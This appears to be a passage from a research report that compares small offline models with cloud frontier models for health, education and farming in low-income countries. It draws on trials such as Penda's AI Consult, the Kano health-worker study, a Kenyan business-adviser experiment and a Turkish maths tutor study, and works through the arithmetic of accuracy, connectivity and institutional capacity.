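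Most people also speak differently from the texts that models learn from. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) cites a test of Nigerian Pidgin that scored how closely a model's text matched a human's. Models adapted to the Pidgin of BBC news scored between 76 and 83 out of 100 on that variety and about 54 on everyday Pidgin. In an Arabic test described by the World Bank, replacing one key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut one leading model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 65 percent. A clinic that tests a chatbot with neatly written questions may therefore overestimate how well it will work in practice.

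Language also affects speed, because a model may need more tokens for the same text in one language than in another. In *The African Language Tax* (2026), Llama 3.1 uses 9.7 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and Gemma 4 uses 2.5 times as many. For Swahili, the ratios are 2.0 and 1.7. At the same number of tokens per second, an answer that takes ten seconds in English would take 97 seconds in Amharic with Llama 3.1 and 25 seconds with Gemma 4.

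### A British model in Viet Nam and an American one in Thailand

Models that use measurements or images have the same trouble when patients or equipment change. Researchers at Oxford built a small neural network that used blood tests and vital signs to identify emergency patients likely to have COVID-19. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested it on patients from two infectious-disease hospitals in Viet Nam. Their main measure was the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen infected patient higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

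| Model | British hospitals | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| British model, fine-tuned on patients from Ho Chi Minh City | – | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| New model, trained only on patients from Ho Chi Minh City | – | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The unchanged model was close to useless in Viet Nam. In Ho Chi Minh City it flagged 91 percent of infected patients but also 86 percent of uninfected ones.

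Only part of this loss comes from the model's British origin. Between 65 and 75 percent of the Vietnamese patients had COVID-19, compared with 4 to 12 percent of the British ones, and the two Vietnamese hospitals took the most severe cases. Their uninfected patients were probably very ill as well, which makes infected and uninfected patients harder to tell apart. That would explain why even a model trained on local patients reached only 0.66. Fine-tuning recovered more than half of the loss in Ho Chi Minh City and did slightly better than training from scratch, though the margins of error overlap. The network was tiny compared with a language model, but it still performed worse in a setting unlike the one it was trained in.

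In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues reported that conditions in Thai clinics hampered Google Health's tool for diabetic eye disease. The tool rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because of the clinics' lighting. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute on the clinics' slow connections, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours during the study. When the tool rejected photographs, nurses read the patients' written histories and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the disease, instead of referring them to a specialist far away.

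The tool's accuracy on clear photographs does not count the photographs it rejects. Suppose it rejects 21 percent of photographs and grades 90 percent of the rest correctly. It then gives a correct result for about 71 of every 100 patients. Better lighting would help such a clinic more than a better model.

### Small and large models on the same task

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the comparison on Nigerian hate speech that the World Bank cites in favour of small models. Four Nigerians from the country's largest ethnic groups labelled about 36,000 tweets. The researchers fine-tuned small models on some 4,000 of the tweets and compared them with GPT-3.5, which they gave no examples or definition of hate speech.

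Each model ranked tweets from most to least suspicious and was scored on average precision, which is high if the hateful tweets are near the top of the list. On tweets that the models had picked out as suspicious, half of them hateful, the best small model scored 90 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 60. On a random sample of 30,000 tweets, which is closer to a moderator's real job, they scored 34 and 3 percent. Only 49 tweets in that sample, about one in 600, were hateful. The small model was again about 30 points ahead but performed badly. Moderators would have to review 9,200 tweets a day to catch 60 percent of the hateful ones.

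Local training data mattered more than size. One small model scored 0.6 percent on the random sample after fine-tuning on American posts and 22.5 percent after fine-tuning on the Nigerian tweets. The version trained on American posts flagged a common Hausa greeting because it contains a word that is a slur in the United States. A fair comparison today would give a current frontier model the same Nigerian examples.

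Adelani and colleagues found a narrower gap in 2024. They tested AfroXLMR-76L, a model with 0.56 billion parameters that had learned from African languages. After training on 400,000 English examples of the sentence-pair test, it got 65.7 percent right in the African languages, against 64.3 percent for GPT-4o. But the small model can only sort text into categories, so it could not attempt the maths problems. Its score also depended on training examples that already existed for this task.

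General models adapted to more languages have a weaker record. LLaMaX is an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that its developers trained further on 100 languages. It scored 24.9 percent in the African languages, compared with 22.5 for the original, but its English score fell from 52.8 to 38.5. GPT-4o scored 59.0 in the African languages. Latam-GPT's early advantage on questions about Latin American culture was over the Meta model it was built on, not over a frontier model. A regional model may still be the best choice for work that cannot leave the country or for a language that large models handle badly, but these results don't show that regional models outperform frontier models in general.

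Two tests on medical questions favour larger models. *AfriMed-QA* (2025) collects about 15,000 questions in English from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Thirty models answered them, and those small enough for a phone or laptop struggled to reach a passing score. Models specialised in medicine did worse than general ones. In Rwanda, Samuel Rutunda and colleagues compared five large models with local clinicians on questions from community health workers. Expert raters scored all five models above the clinicians, and answers in Kinyarwanda were only slightly worse than those in English. The raters judged written answers, so field trials would be needed to show whether patients recover faster.

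### Language models that fit on a phone

Miranda, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality at the Edge*, surveyed 232 papers on multilingual models and on models for phones, laptops and other modest devices. They found that supporting many languages conflicts with running on small devices. Models with more parameters perform better across many languages, but a phone with 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory limits how many parameters a model can have. Each language added to a small model also leaves less capacity for the others. Several teams found that compressing a model harms its multilingual performance. Developers have nonetheless fitted more languages into small models, such as Tiny Aya, which covers 70 languages with 3.35 billion parameters.

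Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. Of the 29 papers that covered a single language, 25 dealt only with making models fit small devices. Only about one paper in eight described a system in use, so there is little evidence of how phone-sized models perform outside the laboratory.

One option for a small model is to cover fewer languages. Tharu is a language of about 1.7 million people in the lowlands of Nepal and northern India. For *TharuChat*, Panth and Maiti (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 3,100 questions and answers about farming, local government and customs. They trained it on a single older graphics chip that researchers can use online for little or no money.

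The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each next token. It fell from over 88 to 2.88, so the model became much better at predicting Tharu text. Lower perplexity makes fluent Tharu more likely but does not make the advice correct. The figure may also overstate the improvement, because the test questions came from the same process as the training questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote most of these questions and answers after the researchers gave it grammar rules and folk tales, and Tharu speakers then corrected them. A large model with the right documents could therefore already write usable Tharu, and the researchers did not compare Gemini's answers with those of the model they trained.

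Small safety filters, which check a chatbot's questions and answers for harmful content, have the same weakness. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), the best filter, with eight billion parameters, scored 98.6 out of 100 in English on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but it did not perform as well in African languages. A health service could therefore adopt a chatbot that works well in Hausa but has a filter that works poorly in that language.

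### What the accuracy of single-task tools measures

How accurate a single-task tool looks depends heavily on who or what it is compared with. For example, in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) tested Nuru, the offline phone application for farmers, on cassava, a root crop that two viruses and a mite often damage. Ten experts agreed on a diagnosis for each of 170 photographs of leaves, and the researchers counted how often others gave the same diagnosis.

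| Who looked at the photographs | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained on cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Farm advisers with training | 49% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Farm advisers without training | 32% |
| Farmers with training | 23% |
| Farmers without training | 12% |

The World Bank is right that the Nuru app beat farm advisers at reading diseased leaves, though the app was still wrong about a third of the time. The 2018 version's accuracy depended on the phone, at 54 percent on one model and 30 percent on another. The 2020 version scored between 62 and 68 percent on all five phones tested.

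In the field, Nuru's diagnosis matched the experts' for 49 percent of single leaves. The figure was 21 percent for leaves from plants with brown streak disease, which often shows on just a few leaves. When users scanned six leaves per plant, Nuru identified 93 percent of plants with mosaic disease, 73 percent of those with brown streak disease and 93 percent of those with mite damage.

Those percentages cover damaged plants only. Nuru correctly classified 90 percent of leaves from healthy plants. If the application called a plant sick whenever any one of six leaves looked sick, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly call 47 percent of healthy plants sick, since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. The real share may be lower, because mistakes on the same plant are seldom independent and the application may combine leaves in another way. But a farmer who pulls up plants on its advice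 needs to know that share too. The experts also made mistakes, agreeing with laboratory tests for the virus on 95 percent of plants for mosaic disease and 81 percent for brown streak.

Cough Against TB, the Indian screening application, correctly flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis. This sensitivity alone doesn't show whether the tool is any good, because a tool that flagged everybody would catch every case. Suppose 1,000 people with a cough use it and 20 have tuberculosis. It finds 18 of them. If it also flags 20 percent of the other 980, the laboratory has 214 people to test, about 12 for each case found. If it flags 60 percent, the laboratory has 606 to test, about 34 for each case found. A district with one laboratory machine might be able to test 214 people but not 606.

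### Speech models with a fixed vocabulary

For filling in forms, Fendji, a computer scientist in Cameroon, proposes a tool even narrower than these, a speech model that recognises only a short list of words. It would replace large language models, which can make up answers and are least reliable in the languages and dialects where people most need them. When an agricultural survey asks which crop a farmer planted, for instance, the model needs to recognise only the names of local crops.

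A fieldworker adds a word by recording people saying it, usually five to ten times. A small neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, so that similar sounds produce similar lists, and the phone stores the average list. When a farmer answers a question, the phone turns the answer into numbers in the same way and finds the closest stored word. If the match is close enough, the phone enters the word in the form. Otherwise it rejects the answer. All of this works offline, and adding a word takes minutes and requires no retraining.

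Such a model can only return crops on its list, but it can confuse one with another. Suppose the minimum similarity is 0.80, and a farmer says "millet" on a windy day. If the recording scores 0.79 for millet and 0.82 for maize, the form will record maize. A higher minimum would prevent this mistake but reject more correct answers. Quantities are also difficult because nobody can record every possible number, and Fendji does not solve this problem.

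Fendji estimates that the model and its word lists would take up 46 to 202 kilobytes, far less than a typical photograph, and would respond within 60 milliseconds on an Android phone. These estimates come from published figures for similar networks, and nobody has yet measured how accurately the system would recognise speech in the field. The system suits surveys in which every answer is on a list. If a mother wants to describe her child's symptoms in her own words, Fendji would pass her request to a community-trained language model such as InkubaLM.

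### How quickly small models catch up

The size of the smallest model that matches the first ChatGPT fell from 540 billion parameters to 3.8 billion in two years, a factor of 142, or a halving about every three and a half months. A model counts as a match if it correctly answers at least 60 percent of a set of English multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. This is weak evidence of how well small models handle African languages or long, open-ended tasks.

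*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists leading models' scores on the same questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in March 2023 and GPT-4o 88.7 percent in May 2024. Small models could catch up quickly on this test partly because the leading models had almost stopped improving on it.

The leading models were still weak in African languages. GPT-4o answered 43 percent of the translated knowledge questions correctly in Twi, close to GPT-3's English score four years earlier, though the translated test covers only five of the original test's subjects. Adelani and colleagues' results also show that a small model can catch up with an older one while both remain of little use. Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters averaged 31.9 percent across their tests in African languages, slightly more than the 30.2 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind the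 first ChatGPT. GPT-4o scored almost twice as high. An institution that works in English can expect a small model to match today's large ones on many tasks within a few years, but one that works in Twi or Ewe has much less reason to expect this unless someone collects more text in the language.

### A better model that is not always there

Tests usually measure only the answers a model gives, but a clinic also has to work when it can't reach the model. Suppose a clinic can reach a cloud model 70 percent of the time, and the model's answers are right 92 percent of the time. Suppose also that an offline model on a phone is right 84 percent of the time and is available 98 percent of the time, because the phone is sometimes broken or out of power. Without a model, staff are right 70 percent of the time.

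With the cloud model, the clinic is right in 0.70 × 92 + 0.30 × 70 = 85.4 percent of cases. With the offline model, it is right in 0.98 × 84 + 0.02 × 70 = 83.7 percent. The clinic does 1.7 percentage points better with the cloud model, even though it cannot reach that model 30 percent of the time.

Clinic staff are right in 70 percent of cases on their own and 92 percent with the cloud model. If the cloud model is reachable for a share r of the time, the clinic is right in 70 + 22r percent of cases. This matches the offline model's 83.7 percent when r is about 0.62, so a clinic that can reach the cloud less often than that would get more cases right with the offline model.

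Small models often lose more accuracy than large ones in local languages. If the offline model is right only 76 percent of the time in the language patients speak, the clinic's overall accuracy with it falls to 75.9 percent. The cloud model then does equally well if the clinic is connected for 27 percent of the working day, so a clinic connected for only a third of the day would do better with the cloud model. The cloud model may lose accuracy too, and if it falls from 92 to 88 percent, the two models do equally well at 33 percent connection.

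The skill of the staff changes the result just as much.

| Staff are right on their own | With the cloud model | With the offline model | Cloud model wins if reachable more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 76.4% | 83.1% | 83% of the time |
| 70% of the time | 85.4% | 83.7% | 62% of the time |
| 80% of the time | 88.4% | 83.9% | 33% of the time |

Clinics with good staff can use a more capable model even if it is often unreachable, because the staff can manage without it. Where staff know least, a weaker model that always works may be better, even though these clinics have the most to gain from expert advice. The choice depends on both the possible gain, which supporters of frontier AI usually stress, and the reliability of the connection, which supporters of small AI usually stress.

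A clinic that can afford to maintain two systems could also install both models and use the offline one whenever the connection fails. It would then get 89.5 percent of cases right, more than with either model alone.

The example assumes that staff always follow the model, that outages are unrelated to how difficult the cases are, and that all mistakes are equally bad. Storms that cut the connection in the rainy season, when malaria is most common, would make the cloud model less useful. A clinic that cares most about a few dangerous cases should do the calculation for those cases alone.

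### The test that would settle it

No published test has yet measured every quantity in this calculation for a real institution. A useful test would give the same local cases, in the words and dialect of the people who bring them, to a current frontier model, a small model adapted to the task, and staff working alone. It would also record how often each model was available during normal work and count unanswered questions and rejected images as failures.

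*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (September 2026) is a plan to compare AI models on translation in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. It will test cloud models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 against open models that run on a local machine, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. One aim is to learn whether local models are good enough for use in Namibia, though the local machine is still far more powerful than a nurse's phone.

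A test also needs enough cases to show a difference between models. About 300 cases per model are enough to distinguish 92 percent accuracy from 84 percent, but distinguishing the clinic's overall results of 85.4 and 83.7 percent would take about 7,000 per model. Few clinics could run a trial that large, and when two systems perform this similarly, cost and control are better grounds for choosing between them. Institutions would also have to repeat the test as models change, which takes little work only if they keep the cases and the correct answers.

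## Whether a more capable system makes up for a weak institution

A correct answer from an AI system helps a patient only if someone in the clinic can act on it. People who study technology in poor countries disagree about how much a more capable system helps an institution with too few trained staff or poor management. Some think it multiplies the ability the institution already has, so weak institutions gain least. Others think weak institutions gain most, because AI can supply the expertise they lack.

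### Amplifier or substitute

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India, holds the first view. He looked into why so few technology projects had helped poor people, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the outcome depended on the organisations running them. Committed, competent groups succeeded, while dysfunctional ones failed however good their technology was.

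Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, gives three reasons why technology tends to widen gaps. First, richer people get more and better technology, because companies design for customers who can pay. Second, the same tool is worth more to people with education, contacts and confidence. In Toyama's example, a university researcher given a day and an internet-connected computer to raise money for charity would raise far more than a poor farmer given the same. Third, people use technology for what they already want to do, which after a long day of labour is often entertainment. Toyama concludes that technology cannot substitute for missing institutional capacity.

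Schools provide some of the evidence. Toyama cites the education researcher Mark Warschauer, who found that computers improved teaching in well-run schools with strong teachers but did nothing, or did harm, in schools that struggled with the basics. In Peru, Julián Cristia and colleagues studied about 320 rural primary schools, some of which had received a laptop for every pupil. After 15 months, the laptops had not improved maths or language scores.

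A laptop mostly gives people information they have to interpret themselves. A language model can do some of the interpreting for them, which is why Bill Gates and others expect AI to help most where specialists are scarcest. Toyama is not convinced, and in his summary of a talk for the conference ICTforAg (2023), he predicted that AI would make well-resourced farms more efficient but have little direct effect on poor smallholders, who lack money, materials and the capacity to use advice.

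AI might amplify the capacity a clinic already has, or it might substitute for capacity the clinic lacks. These two hypotheses predict different results for weak and strong clinics. Suppose a weak clinic treats 20 patients a day correctly and a strong one treats 80. An amplifier might raise both figures by a quarter, to 25 and 100. A substitute might bring any clinic below 60 up to that number, which would help the weak clinic but leave the strong one at 80.

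| | Weak clinic | Strong clinic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Amplifier | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Substitute | 60 | 80 | 20 |

### Who gains from advice

Some of the best evidence that a more capable system can make up for a weak institution comes from customer-support staff at an American software company. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers during chats raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by about 15 percent. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most, and the best workers gained little.

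*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. A randomly chosen group got an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest got a standard business guide, so that any difference would come from the adviser and not just from receiving help. The researchers instructed the adviser to offer three to five practical suggestions suited to a small Kenyan business. For example, it might suggest borrowing from a *chama*, an informal savings group, where a model without these instructions might suggest venture capital.

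Over the next two months, the adviser made no clear difference to average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been below the median at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with it than similar owners with the guide (p = 0.007). Those above the median did about 15 percent better, although this result is less certain and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Both results rely on owners' reports of their own income.

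In an earlier draft, the researchers thought weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this field, weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which raised costs or lowered revenue, while stronger owners picked out specific ones, such as switching to a better car-wash detergent or finding another source of power during blackouts.

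David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise alongside AI, and that human coaches may help supply it. This supports Toyama's argument about capacity. The argument applies even to a fairly well-educated group, since the typical owner in the trial had a college degree.

The two studies probably found different results because their users had to do different things with the advice. After a customer describes a problem, a support worker can send the suggested reply almost unchanged. A shopkeeper has to decide which of five suggestions fits the shop, find the money for it and carry it out. AI can replace expertise more easily when its output is the finished work.

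Tutoring is closer to the first case. Tutor CoPilot used GPT-4 to suggest what online tutors could say next. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from low-income communities in the United States. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was nine points for pupils of the lower-rated tutors.

### Better records and similar patients

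Medical advice falls between these cases, because a clinician must judge the advice and act on it but often has a guideline to follow. The best-studied system is AI Consult, which the Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship.

AI Consult runs in the background of the clinic's electronic medical record. Whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to the model and gets back a colour. Green means there are no concerns. Yellow means there is advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can overrule.

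*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees worked on it.

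The tool's effect depended on the organisation using it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those without it. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, measured how often each clinician ignored red warnings, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. Its engineers also rewrote the software when it became slow, cutting the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had decided that speed mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models.

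A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0 percent of 4,654 without it. After the researchers adjusted for the uneven spread of the groups across clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. But the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

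Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a small reduction. With this many patients, it could reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 percent to about 1.2 percent, but detecting a fall to 1.7 percent would take over 60,000 patients. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who credits the tool with catching a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A few cases like this could be real without showing up in the trial's totals.

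As in the earlier study, the records improved. Reviewers were considerably more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. They also judged 92 percent of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. This time Penda had added no incentives to use the tool.

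A study in Kano, Nigeria, showed that better records do not necessarily mean better care. The study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), involved 21 community health workers, each with three years of training, at two private clinics. A health worker examined each of 660 patients and wrote a plan, then received feedback from a model (GPT-4, according to the World Bank) and could revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

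The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients after reading it. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to what they had done themselves. The advice led workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. It did not help them find more patients who had any of the three conditions.

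This makes Penda's 16 and 13 percent reductions harder to interpret, because they too are based on the judgments of physicians who read notes and never met the patients. Some of the apparent improvement may be in how clinicians wrote their notes.

Neither set of clinics was typical. Agweyu and colleagues think Penda's regular audits and peer reviews left less room for improvement than there would be in a poorer clinic. In Kano, the workers said they would normally refer 77 percent of the patients they saw. Putting a person with the missing skills into a clinic does help. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which posting one extra physician to a Nigerian public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' health.

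### Where advice gets lost

In Kano, the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones, so human oversight, which most plans for medical AI rely on, did little to filter the advice.

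Missing information explains some of the problem. The model did better when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physician's. The text that staff enter can also improve or worsen the advice, as *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes.

An AI tool leads to the right treatment only if several steps all succeed. Suppose a health worker records the important symptoms for 70 percent of patients. The model gives the right advice in 90 percent of those cases, the worker follows it 60 percent of the time, and the clinic has the drug 80 percent of the time. The tool then leads to the right treatment for 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 30 percent, of patients. A perfect model would raise this to 34 percent. Getting workers to follow good advice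 90 percent of the time would raise it to 45 percent.

This is Toyama's claim expressed as arithmetic, and it holds as long as a better model improves only the step it performs. But a more capable model might also improve other steps, by asking about symptoms the worker left out or explaining its advice more convincingly. The trials in Nairobi and Kano used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than current models, so the results do not show what a frontier model could do today.

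### Programmes that add lessons and people

The largest effects in schools come from programmes in which the AI was only one of several additions. Researchers report these gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of 60 percent of it.

In 2024 the World Bank tested an after-school English programme in nine secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, for 90 minutes twice a week over six weeks. A teacher set the topic and guided them. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) reported that pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost. The winners also scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a wider test that included digital skills and knowledge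 of AI.

Pupils of all abilities gained, but those who started with better marks gained more, as Toyama would predict. Girls also gained more than boys. Pupils in the comparison group received no extra lessons, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from up to 18 hours of supervised English. A third group with the same hours and teachers but no AI would have made it possible to separate the two.

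Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) followed about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools in Ghana for eight months to test Rori, an AI mathematics tutor. One group used Rori on a phone at school for two half-hour sessions a week, in addition to normal lessons, and improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the group that had only normal lessons. This is an impressive gain for about $5 a pupil. But scripted lessons did most of the teaching, and the schools set aside the time, provided the phones and made sure that pupils used them.

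PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service for mothers, relies on people too. Rajet Vatsa and colleagues (2025) compared women at 40 health facilities, half of which offered it. The service improved women's knowledge, preparation for birth and care of newborns, each by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When the trial began, the service had not yet adopted its Swahili language model, UlizaLlama. Software sorted the messages by urgency, and help-desk staff handled the questions. The result therefore supports a well-run help desk with simple software, but does not show what the language model adds.

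### Which successes run on small models

Nearly all the language-model trials used a large model in a distant data centre, although users needed only a phone or an old computer. The trials of small models tested single-task tools that read images or signals.

In Blantyre, Malawi, Peter MacPherson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing and a chest X-ray that a computer program read immediately. Among those with tuberculosis, the median time to treatment was 11 days with usual care and one day with the X-ray program. Few participants had the disease, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In Rwanda, Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues (2022) gave some people with diabetes an immediate result from a program that reads photographs of the eye, while others waited several days for a human grader. Among those referred for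 treatment, 52 percent of the people who got an immediate result went to the specialist, compared with 40 percent of those who waited. In both trials, much of the benefit came from giving patients a result before they went home.

Little evidence of this quality comes from small hospitals and schools in rich countries. The closest example in health care is a trial by Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues (2021) at 45 clinics and hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin, some of them rural. A program read patients' heart tracings for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Clinicians who saw its results diagnosed the condition in 2.1 percent of patients, and those who did not diagnosed it in 1.6 percent. All the sites belonged to the Mayo Clinic, which could confirm the diagnosis and treat it, so the trial provides little evidence about isolated hospitals. For small organisations, *Towards Designing for Resilience*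 (2026) describes an AI business-planning tool at a small business centre. The paper draws on interviews with ten entrepreneurs and support staff, and does not measure whether the plans helped anyone.

| Trial | What did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice, Kenya | Large model | No average gain, weaker firms did worse |
| AI Consult, Nairobi, reviewed notes | Large model, with coaching | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
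| AI Consult, Nairobi, patients | Large model, without added incentives | No clear change in treatment failure |
| Health workers, Kano | Large model | Little or no improvement |
| After-school English, Edo | Large model and teachers | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Rori, Ghana | Scripted lessons and a large model | 0.37 standard deviations |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Help desk and simple software | Under 0.1 standard deviations |
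| Chest X-rays, Malawi | Single-task model | Treatment after 1 day, not 11 |
| Eye photographs, Rwanda | Single-task model | 52% saw the specialist, not 40% |
| Heart tracings, United States | Single-task model | 2.1% diagnosed, not 1.6% |

The table does not show that small models do better than large ones. The single-task trials measured steps the tool affects directly, such as whether a patient received a result in time, while the Nairobi trial counted treatment failures across every kind of illness. The table does fit the earlier argument that narrow tools suit tasks with a clear next step. It also means supporters of small AI cannot cite Rori or the Edo trial as evidence for small models.

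Trials of small language models with real patients or pupils are harder to find. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama for Nigerian mothers. The maternal health version scored 4.9 percent higher than the original model on a set of questions, but the study did not follow any mothers.

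### What organised surroundings contribute

An institution can also make a task easier for the model. Drawing on an article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, Ravindran and colleagues argue that a model needs less capability in a well-prepared setting, which provides structure and checks the model would otherwise have to supply itself. They describe three layers of preparation: legibility, actionability and verifiability. In a clinic, these would mean records that software can read, a system that can turn an output into a prescription or referral, and a way to find out whether the output was right. They think India's public digital systems provide the first two layers but not yet the third, which is the hardest.

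In 2019 and 2020, before it used language models, Penda built simple decision trees into its medical record to remind clinicians what the national guidelines advised for common conditions. Within 12 months, alongside other efforts to improve quality, the share of visits that followed the guidelines rose from 40 percent, the national level, to more than 90 percent. There was no comparison group, and the decision trees covered only some conditions. Even so, this software, which used no AI, probably did more for those conditions than GPT-4o has since done for treatment failure. It could work only because Penda already had electronic records and managers who checked them.

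The same reasoning suggests, conversely, that a poorly organised institution may need a more capable model, though Ravindran and colleagues do not state this. A simple rule can check the dose of a malaria drug if the record already contains the child's age, weight and test result. But when a health worker has only a paper notebook and a mother's spoken account, the tool has to interpret the account, detect that the child's weight is missing, and prompt the health worker for it. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, tested a model "out of the box" in Kano partly because many health workers in poor countries keep no records, which leaves no local data for training.

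If both the amplification claim and this converse are right, the weakest institutions need the most capable models and also get the least from them. Such an institution could buy a more capable model, or improve its records and management and use a simpler one. Better organisation would help every patient, including those treated without the tool, but it takes years and needs managers whom a poor clinic may not have, whereas a capable model is available immediately. The trials in Kano and Nairobi cannot show which choice is better, because both took place in clinics that had electronic records and written protocols.

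### Withholding answers on purpose

A tool sometimes works better when it does less than it could. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils in a Turkish secondary school. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with only their notes and textbook, a second could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third used GPT-4 as a tutor that gave hints but withheld the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils usually make on it.

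| Group | Score in practice, compared with notes only | Score in an exam without AI, compared with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer, which got them through the exercise without learning the method. The tutor prevented this loss, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had only their notes. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning, and a school relying on them would have judged both tools a great success.

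The two tools used the same model, so the limits did not depend on its size or cost. Withholding answers took more work than giving them because teachers had to prepare material for every problem. A school with few capable maths teachers would struggle to do this for a whole syllabus, but a ministry could do it once for all schools.

Whether a limit is right depends on the task's purpose. A pupil has to learn to solve the equation, but a nurse who needs a drug dose during an emergency should be given it. The school's approach makes more sense for trainee nurses, since they will one day work without the tool.

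### Loss of skill

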